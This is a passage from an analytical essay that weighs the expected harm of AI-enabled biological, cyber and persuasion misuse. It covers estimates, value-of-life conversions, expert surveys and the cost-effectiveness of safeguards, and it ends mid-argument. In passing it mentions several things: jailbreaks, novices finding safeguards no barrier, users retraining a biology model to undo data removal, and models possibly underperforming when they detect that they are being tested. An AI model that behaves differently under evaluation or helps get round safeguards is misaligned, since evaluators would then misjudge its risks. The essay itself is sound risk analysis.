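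Critics think the results are even worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with 15 added between early September and early November. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checks VulnCheck's figures, notes that the company sells data on software flaws. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products, so these open-source figures probably make Glasswing look less effective than it is. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing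 Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust its data without the details they would need to judge it.

The critics have a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws and found that only one was real, with low severity. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search, says that projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. It checks each flaw and supplies proof before a maintainer sees it. This suggests that better reports get fixed more often, though Anthropic can't check its findings fast enough. The foundation behind many JavaScript projects closed its security desk from September 17 to October 6 to give its people a rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and that no emergency came up during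 the break.

A backlog of flaws doesn't measure harm, because a flaw that only Anthropic and a maintainer know about is no more dangerous than it was before anyone found it. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only 2 of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The danger comes when attackers get a model that can find the same flaws. Publishing a patch can also help them, because it reveals where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves users less time to update.

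The evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's hope for cyber defense only where software has paid engineers to fix it. Organizations with such engineers can use AI to fix their own code very quickly. Business customers of a Claude security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But much of the software those organizations rely on has no paid engineers.

### Computers that nobody patches

Some vulnerable machines are never patched. A hospital scanner or factory controller may run for twenty years on software its maker no longer supports, and replacing the software can mean replacing the machine. When WannaCry struck in 2017, about 400 million computers were running Windows 8 or older, and those without the patch could be infected.

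Other operators lack money or information. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that private companies own most American infrastructure and mostly don't have to cooperate with the government. The agency that would coordinate the response to a major attack has no clear authority over other agencies. Some of the centers that share warnings about attacks now charge membership fees after funding cuts, which is hardest on small organizations.

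Hurried patching can also break things. Anthropic advises organizations to spend less time testing patches before installing them, but those tests are meant to catch faulty patches. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Releasing the update in stages would have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike later promised to do this. The update changed how the software detected attacks rather than fixing a flaw, but a rushed patch could fail in the same way.

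Backups are the other main defense, and they work only if an attack can't reach them. NotPetya came close to wiping all the data of the shipping company Maersk. One server in Ghana survived because a blackout had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

### Answering persuasion

Fact-checks work fairly well on the people who read them. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But people who saw a false claim may never see the correction, and fact-checkers can't see a private conversation between a voter and a chatbot.

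Labels are less promising. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI and told some participants that AI had written them. Most of those participants believed the label, but it didn't make the messages noticeably less persuasive. Warnings on false stories can even backfire. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when only some false headlines carry a warning, people find the false headlines without one more believable.

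Competing messages may be the best defense against AI persuasion in an ordinary election, because both sides can use the same AI and the same facts. They help little where one side controls the media, or where people don't know that their chatbot is biased.

### Speed, reversibility and who must act

| | Biological | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of response** | 326 days to the first COVID-19 vaccine; the goal is 100 | Roughly two weeks to three months for most users to install a patch | Hours or days to publish a correction, which many people never see |
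| **What people can undo** | Outbreaks end, but deaths are permanent and the disease may stay | Owners can restore machines and data that they have backed up, but can't make stolen secrets private again | Most changes of opinion fade within months; a war or a lost democracy may not be reversible |
| **Who must act** | Governments, drug companies, health workers and most of the public | Software makers, then whoever runs each machine | Media, online platforms, rival campaigns and sometimes courts |

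Amodei is right that contagious pathogens are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. The response is slower, more people have to take part, and the main harm is permanent. These problems also compound, since a late vaccine has to reach more people in less time. IPPS lists vaccine hesitancy among the remaining obstacles, so a persuasion campaign could weaken the defense against a pandemic.

The comparison is less clear for other attacks. If a biological agent doesn't spread from person to person, doctors have a limited number of patients to treat. In cyber defense, recently discovered weaknesses in cryptography will take much longer to fix than an ordinary flaw.

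A ranking that uses Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic already accounts for weak defenses, because the figure comes from past epidemics and reflects how well people responded to them. If defenses improve, the figure should come down.

### Build defenses or restrict AI?

The most obvious response to weak pandemic defenses is to strengthen those defenses. It doesn't follow that anyone should restrict AI. Better defenses would work regardless of who made the pathogen or which AI model helped. They would also work against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, which chatbot filters can't stop.

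Reducing the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 from 27.5% to 8.1% per decade would save about 68,000 lives a year on average. This assumes that each such pandemic kills 3.5 million people, the number that Marani and colleagues counted for the first 72 weeks of COVID-19. Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 deaths a year through lone attackers. The 8.1% may well be optimistic, since it depends on getting vaccines to people as well as inventing them, but even a third of the benefit would save more lives than preventing all of those additional deaths. Restrictions can also weaken defense if they keep vaccine researchers from using the best models.

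Those who rank biological misuse highest argue that defenses against it take years to build and that AI is improving faster. Five years after the 100 Days Mission began, its target is still out of reach and several of its main funders are spending less. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, AI models became able to guide a user accurately through making a live human virus during roughly the last year of that period. Amodei accepts that new technology could eventually give defenders the advantage, but until then he wants preventive safeguards to be the main protection, with DNA screening as an addition.

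This reply is convincing for vaccines and antiviral drugs, which need long research programs and trials. It is weaker for screening and protective equipment, which don't require a scientific breakthrough. Governments could require DNA companies to check their orders, and could stockpile reusable respirators. Delaying these measures is a political choice that AI companies can't make for governments.

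It is also unclear how long restrictions should last. Glasswing used a temporary restriction to give defenders time, and for software that may be enough if Halstead and Righetti are right that the advantage can start to shift to defenders within 6 to 12 months. Nobody can give a similar estimate for biology. A restriction meant to last until the world can stop a pandemic could last for decades if governments keep cutting the programs that build that ability.

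## Which kind of misuse comes out worst when the estimates are set side by side?

Nobody has estimated the additional harm from all three kinds of misuse with a single method. The few published figures each measure something slightly different. They aren't independent, since Righetti wrote or co-wrote three of the studies behind them.

### The published figures

| Scenario | What AI can do in it | Additional harm per year | What the figure counts |
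|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics started by lone attackers (Righetti) | Raises science graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points and helps them write satisfactory attack plans | 12,000 deaths, or about $100 billion | Deaths only |
| First major worm of the year (Halstead and Righetti) | Enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits | $1–10 billion | Economic damage from one attack |
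| Cybercrime rises by 20% (Lukosiute and colleagues) | Not specified | $100 billion | Stolen money, repairs and spending on defense |
| Cybercrime after a public release (Anterola and colleagues) | Takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts | $68 billion | The same, with no allowance for defenders' use of AI |
| Persuasion | – | No comparable figure | – |

The estimates for biological misuse and a 20% rise in cybercrime are both $100 billion, far above the worm's, but the tie means very little because Lukosiute and colleagues only calculated how far cybercrime would have to rise to reach a $100 billion threshold. They left open whether AI will cause such a rise. The biological and worm figures are forecasts, but each applies only if AI reaches a certain level.

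Turning one of these figures into a forecast for next year requires multiplying it by the chance that AI reaches that level and by the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards. If that chance were 50% and safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, $100 billion would become $5 billion. The chance and the share could both easily differ between biology and cyber, and that alone could reverse their ranking.

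The scenarios also assume different kinds of release. Righetti assumes no new protections, while Halstead and Righetti assume an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The $68 billion estimate is for a model that the public uses through its developer's service. Anterola and colleagues double it to $136 billion if the model is open-weight, and cut it to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it.

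About 73% of the $68 billion comes from everyday crime such as phishing and invoice fraud, where defenders can use AI too. If better defenses prevented half of this harm, the total would fall to $43 billion. By the same calculation, a model that never completed a network takeover would still add about $50 billion. The figure therefore depends mostly on an assumption about ordinary crime and little on the ability that the simulated network tests.

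There is no measured figure for persuasion. In the invented example of AI-written falsehoods about vaccines, the 2,000 deaths a year would amount to a loss of about $3 billion to $18 billion, using the values analysts put on a life. That is about the same as the figure for the worm, or somewhat higher.

### What price on a life?

Righetti converted the biological estimate from deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which policy analysts base on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $875 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti uses this $8.75 million figure, which follows US government guidance. Multiplying it by 12,000 deaths gives $105 billion, rounded to $100 billion.

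Other values are defensible, and an appendix to the study lists several. One is $3 million per death, which assumes that each victim loses 30 years of life valued at $100,000 a year. Another, adjusted for income, is $1.3 million. The appendix marks the $3 million figure as preferred, but the headline estimate uses $8.75 million.

The table shows what the additional deaths would be worth at three of these values. The figures in brackets show how far cybercrime would have to rise from $500 billion a year to do the same harm.

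| Additional deaths per year | At $8.75 million each | At $3 million | At $1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (Righetti) | $105 billion (21%) | $36 billion (7%) | $16 billion (3%) |
| 6,000 (median of all 11 reviewers) | $53 billion (11%) | $18 billion (4%) | $8 billion (1.6%) |
| 2,000 (the six subject experts alone) | $18 billion (3.5%) | $6 billion (1.2%) | $2.6 billion (0.5%) |
| 50,000 (AI also finds more dangerous viruses) | $438 billion (88%) | $150 billion (30%) | $65 billion (13%) |

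The break-even rise in cybercrime therefore varies from 0.5% to 88%. Uncertainty about the $500 billion figure widens the range further. The percentages halve if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year and are five times as large if it costs $100 billion.

Biology looks worse than the worm in most of the table. The value of 12,000 deaths would fall below $10 billion, the top of the worm range, only if a life were valued at less than about $830,000. But if the subject experts are right, biology falls inside the worm range at either of the two lower values of a life.

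The lower values seem fairer for a worldwide comparison, because the American value is based on what people with American incomes will pay. Lukosiute and colleagues scale cybercrime losses to the world by the size of economies, so a dollar lost in Kenya counts the same as a dollar lost in New York. As Righetti points out, losing $100 hurts a rural Kenyan farmer far more than a New York banker. An analyst who values the farmer's life at the American rate should also give extra weight to the farmer's stolen $100. If cybercrime takes the same share of income everywhere, and the average income in rich countries is the baseline, this weighting multiplies the losses by about four. Using a lower value of life or giving poor people's losses more weight raises the estimated harm of cyber misuse relative to biological misuse.

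The $100 billion, however, leaves out the economic damage of an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about $570,000 per death. Including it would raise the biological figures by less than 7% if each death is valued at the American figure, but by more than 40% if each is valued at $1.3 million.

### Medians and means

The 12,000 deaths are the difference between two medians. Righetti's simulation draws thousands of combinations of plausible inputs, and the median result in the AI scenario is 14,000 deaths a year. But expected harm is a mean, which can be far above the median when a distribution has a long upper tail.

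Righetti gave the reviewers an example of this. An epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. In half of all cases the toll is only 10,000, yet the average is about 1 million, and nearly all of it comes from the last possibility. (The study gives the average as 1.4 million, which looks like an arithmetic slip.)

The headline numbers show part of the gap. Multiplying a yearly chance of 1.05% by an average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, almost twice the reported 14,000. The same multiplication gives 3,750 for the baseline, so the additional harm would be about 22,500 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

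That calculation still uses a median for the probability. To illustrate what a full average might look like, suppose that the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution with the same 90% interval that Righetti reports for the AI scenario, 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. The spread *σ* of the logarithm and the ratio of the mean to the median are then

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(305{,}000/1{,}200)}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 1.68, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 4.1$$

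This distribution has a median of about 19,000, somewhat above the reported median, and a mean of about 79,000. The mean for the baseline interval is about 9,000, so the additional harm would be about 70,000 deaths a year, nearly six times the headline figure.

The mean of 79,000 deaths a year is an illustration, not a better estimate. Half of it comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where the values depend only on the shape of the curve. Dropping every value above a million deaths a year would lower the mean to about 60,000. Righetti also warned reviewers that a badly chosen log-normal can miss the true mean in either direction, and in the worked example the two untrimmed curves each miss it by a factor of between two and three.

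The average death toll of an epidemic depends heavily on whether the largest epidemics are counted. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Using means instead of medians would raise the estimate for biology much more than the estimates for cyber. The interval for the cost of cybercrime, $100 billion to $1 trillion, is narrower, and a log-normal fitted to it has a mean only 1.3 times its median. The intervals for the worm estimates span one to two powers of ten, so their means would be between 1.3 and 2.7 times their medians. At $1.3 million a life, 70,000 deaths come to about $91 billion, so using means almost offsets the effect of using the lowest value of a life.

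The estimate of 12,000 deaths depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack. It falls to about 2,000 if the lower rate in Righetti's appendix is right for everyone without a biology PhD. The inputs are also multiplied together, so errors in them compound. In Righetti's tests, raising science graduates' laboratory success to about 10% alone leaves the total below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million alone leaves it below 33,000, but raising both takes it above 100,000.

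### Is stolen money a loss?

When a scammer takes $1,000 from a pensioner, the scammer gains what the pensioner loses. An economist might call this a transfer and count as harm only the resources the crime uses up, such as the scammer's working time, the bank's investigation and the antivirus software. An epidemic has no such offset, because nobody gains the years of life the victims lose.

On the strictest version of this view, the real cost of cybercrime is much lower than $500 billion. The $100 billion spent on defense is a real cost, but nearly all of the $200 billion that individuals lose is a transfer. The $200 billion in business losses includes both payments to criminals and spending on repairs. If half of those business losses are transfers, the real cost of cybercrime is about $200 billion a year, and a 20% rise would add $40 billion instead of $100 billion.

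But there is no obvious reason to count the scammer's gain. A city that installs better locks doesn't subtract the burglars' lost income from the benefits. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that theft wastes a lot of society's resources, because thieves put effort into stealing as long as it pays and everyone else puts effort into stopping them. AI complicates this argument a little, since a thief who automates the work uses less effort for each dollar stolen.

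Counting stolen money in full seems better for ranking harms to victims. But the dollar figures for cybercrime and epidemic deaths then measure different things, because theft transfers money rather than destroying it. Someone who cares only about total wealth could fairly cut the cyber figures by half or more.

### One large disaster or many small ones?

Expected harm treats a million deaths in one disaster as exactly as bad as a million separate deaths. Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants often keep the two apart with a frequency–number curve, or F–N curve. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve shows *F*(*N*), the number of accidents per year that kill at least *N* people. Adding up its height at every *N* gives the expected deaths:

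$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_{N=1}^{\infty} F(N)$$

In the invented case, the curve for the hospital attacks is 100 at *N* = 1 and zero after that. The curve for the virus is only 0.0001, but it stays at that height until *N* reaches a million. Each curve adds up to 100 deaths a year.

Regulators draw a limit on the same chart, and its slope shows how much extra weight they give to large accidents. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million years. An accident ten times as deadly therefore has to be a hundred times as rare, whereas a limit based only on expected deaths would require it to be ten times as rare.

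Even a mild version of this attitude has a huge effect when applied to pandemics. Suppose an accident that kills *N* people counts as *N*<sup>1.2</sup> deaths instead of *N*. Each death in an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would then count as much as 19 deaths that happen one at a time. With an exponent of 1.1, it would count as much as about four, and with an exponent of 2, which roughly matches the Dutch slope, as much as 2.5 million. The Dutch designed their limit for single plants, where the largest possible accident is small, and it gives absurd results on this scale.

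The better reason to give large disasters extra weight is that they do disproportionate damage. When a hundred thousand people fall ill in one month, hospitals run out of beds and people with other illnesses die too. Food supplies may fail, governments may fall, and a society that could absorb the same losses over a century may not recover. Anyone who counts future generations has a further reason to give more weight to the few disasters that could end in extinction.

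These are additional harms, and an analyst can add them directly to the average harm per attack. Also multiplying by an aversion factor would count them twice. If the factor stands for something else, it is hard to say what, because a death in a hospital attack is just as bad for the victim and the family as a death in an attack that kills many people at once. A government that consistently applied such a factor would sometimes let more people die in total to avoid the chance of many dying together.

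A moderate position would be to use plain expected deaths but high estimates of the indirect harm from the largest events, which would favor biology. At $3 million a life, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do $7.5 trillion of harm before counting indirect effects. That is 50 times the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti use as a rough upper limit for a single worm.

### Do thresholds decide the ranking in advance?

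Applying a threshold to each incident separately prioritizes catastrophes much more strongly than a mild aversion to catastrophe does, because incidents below the threshold get zero weight.

A rule that counted only incidents causing $1 billion or more in damage would discard more than 99.9% of the expected cyber harm estimated by Anterola and colleagues. They divide the $68 billion among ten kinds of attack. Only two kinds, both aimed at infrastructure or whole nations, do that much damage on average when they succeed, and those two account for about $10 million of the total. The same rule would discard none of the harm in Righetti's model, which counts only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people. The division among attacks is the researchers' guess, but the result would hold even if the division changed a lot, because cybercrime consists mostly of small thefts.

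Whether the harm comes from one incident or many also matters more than it should. The WannaCry worm would count as one incident. If criminals used an AI agent to break into the same 230,000 computers one by one, they could do the same damage without any single break-in coming near the threshold.

So a developer who starts from single-incident thresholds has largely decided which misuse ranks worst before estimating anything. Such thresholds can still be sensible, because few institutions are ready for a sudden catastrophe, while police, banks and insurers already deal with routine crime and AI companies have ordinary usage policies against it. That is a reason to divide up the work, but it doesn't show that the routine harm is smaller.

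Some rules treat harm differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assess the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover many smaller attacks that AI has multiplied.

### How experts rank the dangers

Expert judgment may settle the order if the models can't. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, run in late 2025 with 272 AI experts, that covered 24 risks over the following five years.

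The combined category of weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top. The experts gave it a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organizations and governments added no new safeguards (95% interval, 15% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

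The category combines biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, so the study can't show whether biological or cyber misuse is worse. A separate category, "dangerous capabilities", scored 21.5% and also covers weapons, hacking and persuasion.

Persuasion is hard to place for a different reason. False information was among the five most severe risks, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but that category covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. Deliberate campaigns fall under disinformation and influence, which was not among the five most severe, though 22.1% of experts named it as a top concern, not far behind weapons and cyberattacks.

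The definition of "catastrophic" causes more trouble. An outcome qualified if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. These thresholds equate a life with $100,000, a small fraction of any value placed on a life in Righetti's appendix. If experts counted losses that build up over the five years, a lasting 4% rise in cybercrime would have qualified. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different ones in mind. They also describe the probabilities as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. The 21% could mostly reflect the chance of financial losses, so it gives little support to a claim about pandemics.

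Axios' *Behind the Curtain* nevertheless uses the study in an article about pathogens, noting that the category includes help with biological weapons. Its other evidence is more directly about biology. When the reporters privately ask AI leaders which risk worries them most, "almost all" name a killer pathogen. Axios also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons.

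That is good evidence of what these people fear but weaker evidence about expected harm, because someone asked for the most worrying risk may well name the worst possible outcome, whatever its probability. Their expertise is also in AI, while much of the disagreement is about laboratory work and terrorism.

### Is the biological evidence good enough for a number?

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support a quantitative threshold. They wanted a trigger for stronger safeguards that would work for every company and that outsiders could check. For cyber, they proposed a model's first complete takeover of the simulated network, but they could find no equivalent for biology.

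The estimates are hard to compare partly because there have been no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against breach reports and victim surveys, but they have no real cases for checking the number of biological attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success. More careful interviews with experts can sharpen these guesses but can't test them.

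None of the available tests of AI models is adequate for a trigger, which would need a test that the best models haven't already maxed out, that several companies accept and that covers every stage of an attack. Written questions about planning have become too easy, and harder tests of laboratory troubleshooting cover only one stage. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering every stage, but outsiders can't repeat them, and the results don't follow a steady trend. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while the later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. These differences may be noise, because the samples were small and no uncertainty intervals were published. Scores may also understate a model's ability if it detects that it is being tested.

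Even the structure of the calculation is open to dispute. If an attack requires a chain of steps, one step with a very low chance of success makes the whole attack unlikely to succeed. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a step, and a model that includes only one will understate the danger. With three independent routes that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%.

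This is compatible with Righetti's 12,000 deaths because the two studies have different purposes. A threshold that binds every company needs a number that an auditor can reproduce, which expert judgment can't provide. Someone who has to divide up a budget this year will use judgment anyway, and an explicit judgment with a wide interval is better than an unstated one. The thin evidence is a good reason to distrust biology's position in any ranking, but not to lower the estimate, which could be ten times too high or ten times too low.

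The cyber estimates are also somewhat unreliable, since nobody has measured how much cybercrime AI causes. But researchers can roughly estimate how much cybercrime there is, which nobody can do for attempts to start an epidemic.

### One year or ten

If both expected harms stayed the same from year to year, counting ten years instead of one would multiply both by ten and leave their order unchanged. But an epidemic would become more likely to occur within the period. At a yearly chance of 1.05%, the chance that no lone attacker starts an epidemic is 99% in the first year and 90% over ten years, so after ten years cyber misuse will very probably have done more harm. In the remaining 10% of cases, a single epidemic of average size would do $7.5 trillion of harm, valuing each life at $3 million. That is several times the harm from ten years of cybercrime at an extra $100 billion a year.

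The ranking can change if the rates change over time. AI that helps criminals is already available, while nobody has shown that a model can coach novices through making a virus. Software defenses may also improve faster than pandemic defenses. The next table combines the published figures with invented assumptions about timing, and values a life at $3 million.

| Assumption | First year | Ten years |
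|---|---|---|
| Cyber: defenders halve the extra harm each year | $68 billion | $136 billion |
| Cyber: new models keep the extra harm constant | $68 billion | $680 billion |
| Biology: AI reaches the required level now | $36 billion | $360 billion |
| Biology: AI reaches it after two years | $0 | $288 billion |

In the first year, cyber is worse on every line. Over ten years, biology is worse if defenders steadily catch up with criminals, and cyber is worse if they don't. The arrival date of the biological capability matters less than the speed of software defense. (At the American value of a life, biology would already be ahead in the first year if AI had reached the required level.)

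A developer's choice of time horizon can therefore unintentionally make one danger look worse than another. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers who set capability thresholds count expected costs over roughly the first 6 to 12 months. This makes sense for worms, because defenders may start to benefit after that. In biology, a science graduate who began on the day a model was released might spend most of that period learning the laboratory work, and any epidemic that followed would not be counted.

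## Does higher expected harm mean biological misuse should get more safeguards?

A ranking by expected harm shows which misuse does the most damage, but not where the next million dollars of safeguards would prevent the most. These can differ, because some dangers already have strong safeguards and some are cheaper to reduce than others. To compare two possible safeguards, a developer needs this ratio for each:

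$$\frac{\text{harm prevented per year}}{\text{yearly cost of the safeguard} + \text{value of the legitimate use lost}}$$

The formula should include lost legitimate use, because a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher does harm even if it costs the company nothing. In a hypothetical example, a developer can add one filter that would remove a tenth of the remaining harm.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
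| Additional harm per year without safeguards | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Share that existing safeguards prevent | 95% | 20% |
| Harm that remains | $5 billion | $48 billion |
| Harm the new filter prevents | $0.5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Cost of the filter | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Legitimate use lost | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| **Harm prevented per dollar of cost** | **$2.50** | **$4.36** |

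Biological misuse is the larger danger, but an additional dollar spent on cyber safeguards prevents more harm. This doesn't justify cutting funding for the existing biological safeguards, which prevent $95 billion of harm a year.

The result also depends on how much legitimate work the cyber filter blocks. If the filter cost security researchers $3 billion a year instead of $1 billion, it would prevent only about $1.55 of harm per dollar, and biology would rank first again. The cost could easily be high because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI models that find flaws are powerful tools for defenders who have trusted access and can quickly fix what they find. A filter that exempts vetted defenders would therefore cost much less than one that treats everyone alike.

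### How much do safeguards reduce the danger?

Nobody knows how many attacks safeguards have prevented, so the best available evidence is forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% in that case. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline of 0.3%, if three further things were true:

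- all leading models were closed, so that people could use them only through their developers;
- developers protected them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules;
- major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

The whole package would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, reversing about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the package would save 850 lives a year on average. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would save about 21,000.

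AI companies could claim only part of this benefit. Governments and DNA companies would do the DNA screening, and no single developer can keep every leading model closed. A company deciding whether to improve its own filter needs to know the effect of that filter alone, which must be much smaller than the total.

Answers about hypothetical AI may also be a poor guide to what forecasters will think once the AI exists. The median expert expected the yearly chance to reach 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters later that year, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was only 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and the later ones may have been allowing for safeguards, but a fivefold gap is still large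 enough to take seriously.

Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies for cyber misuse. One was keeping a model that could develop elite exploits closed and training it to refuse requests for them, and the other was the four-month head start for defenders. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would make a $10 billion worm less likely than immediate open release would. But respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help, and some expected little effect. Some also argued that eventually publishing the weights would cancel the benefit of the head start.

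Paying outsiders to report software flaws might be better value than either policy. Halstead and Righetti note that Apple, Google and Microsoft each spend roughly tens of millions of dollars on these rewards. If doubling them cost $100 million a year, it would break even by preventing between 1% and 10% of the $1 billion to $10 billion in yearly damage that AI might add through worms.

### Whom do safeguards stop?

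Respondents in the worm survey expected a closed model's safeguards to work mainly against less skilled attackers. Skilled attackers are better at getting around a filter and at passing for legitimate researchers, and they need less help. Many respondents also worried that a sophisticated group would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits to others. In the survey's scenario, the model had only enough security to stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker.

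Safeguards of this kind are well suited to the biological danger that Righetti models. With the model's central values, people without a biology PhD account for about 88% of the risk that AI adds, so a safeguard that stopped all of them but no PhDs would prevent most of the added harm. It would do much less against the trained scientists and organized groups that many biosecurity experts fear more.

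In SaferAI's models of cyber misuse, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, so stopping only the amateurs would leave a larger share of the harm. Fraud is also hard to filter, because a payment reminder looks the same whether or not the invoice is real. Deceptive political campaigns request much the same text as honest ones. Developers may learn more from patterns across many accounts than from any single request. Respondents in the worm survey thought keeping a model on its developer's own service would help expose such patterns, although it would still be hard to tell attackers from researchers.

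Safeguards may not stop even beginners. In the 2026 trial in which novices did biology tasks on a computer, nearly 90% of participants found the models' safeguards no meaningful barrier, according to the AI data company Scale AI. The tasks had both legitimate and harmful uses, so a filter aimed narrowly at weapons might have been right to allow many of them. But the result should make forecasters less confident that refusals will stop most untrained people.

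### What open-weight models leave a developer able to prevent

A developer's safeguards prevent less harm if the people they turn away can go elsewhere. Suppose they stop 90% of would-be attackers from getting help, and half of those people switch to an open-weight model that is 80% as useful. The safeguards then prevent 54% of the harm instead of 90%. If all of them switch, the safeguards prevent only 18%. The group working on the chikungunya virus, for example, switched when Claude refused its request.

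Open-weight models have also been catching up quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how, in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead within months, and DeepSeek then came close again with an update. If this pattern continues, safeguards on a closed model will mostly delay misuse until a comparable open-weight model is released.

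How much that time helps depends on the kind of misuse. In cyber defense, a few months are useful because software companies can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. In biology, a few months are too short to build better vaccine programs, though DNA synthesis companies could start screening orders more carefully. For persuasion, the delay helps very little, since small open-weight models can already persuade people well.

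Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Its paper on the tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), concluded that the model added minimal risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI may well have been right about its own model, but each release joins the existing models that the next one is compared with.

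A developer can leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data, but users may be able to undo this protection by training the model further. CSIS reports that users have already done so with Evo, a model for biological design, using the kind of viral data its developers had removed.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would lead to about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping the models closed with good safeguards. The estimate starts from a pandemic like COVID-19, with some 30 million deaths, and an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in its yearly chance. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so most of the total must come from a larger increase or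 from worse pandemics.

### Acting without good estimates

One argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that a developer can remove an unnecessary filter later, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. This is a good reason to take more care over epidemics than over most fraud, though a war or the loss of a democracy may be just as hard to reverse. Caution can also do permanent harm if it delays a treatment and patients die.

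Righetti concludes that the biological risk "demands action, but not overreaction". Preventing even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year has to compete with other public health priorities. Righetti therefore prefers targeted measures, such as filters on a model's output and controls on who can use it, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

Another approach is to spread effort across several dangers. This makes sense if the first safeguards against each danger do the most good. Suppose that biological misuse would do $80 billion of harm a year and cyber misuse $20 billion, and that each unit of effort halves the harm that remains. A developer with four units has these options, among others:

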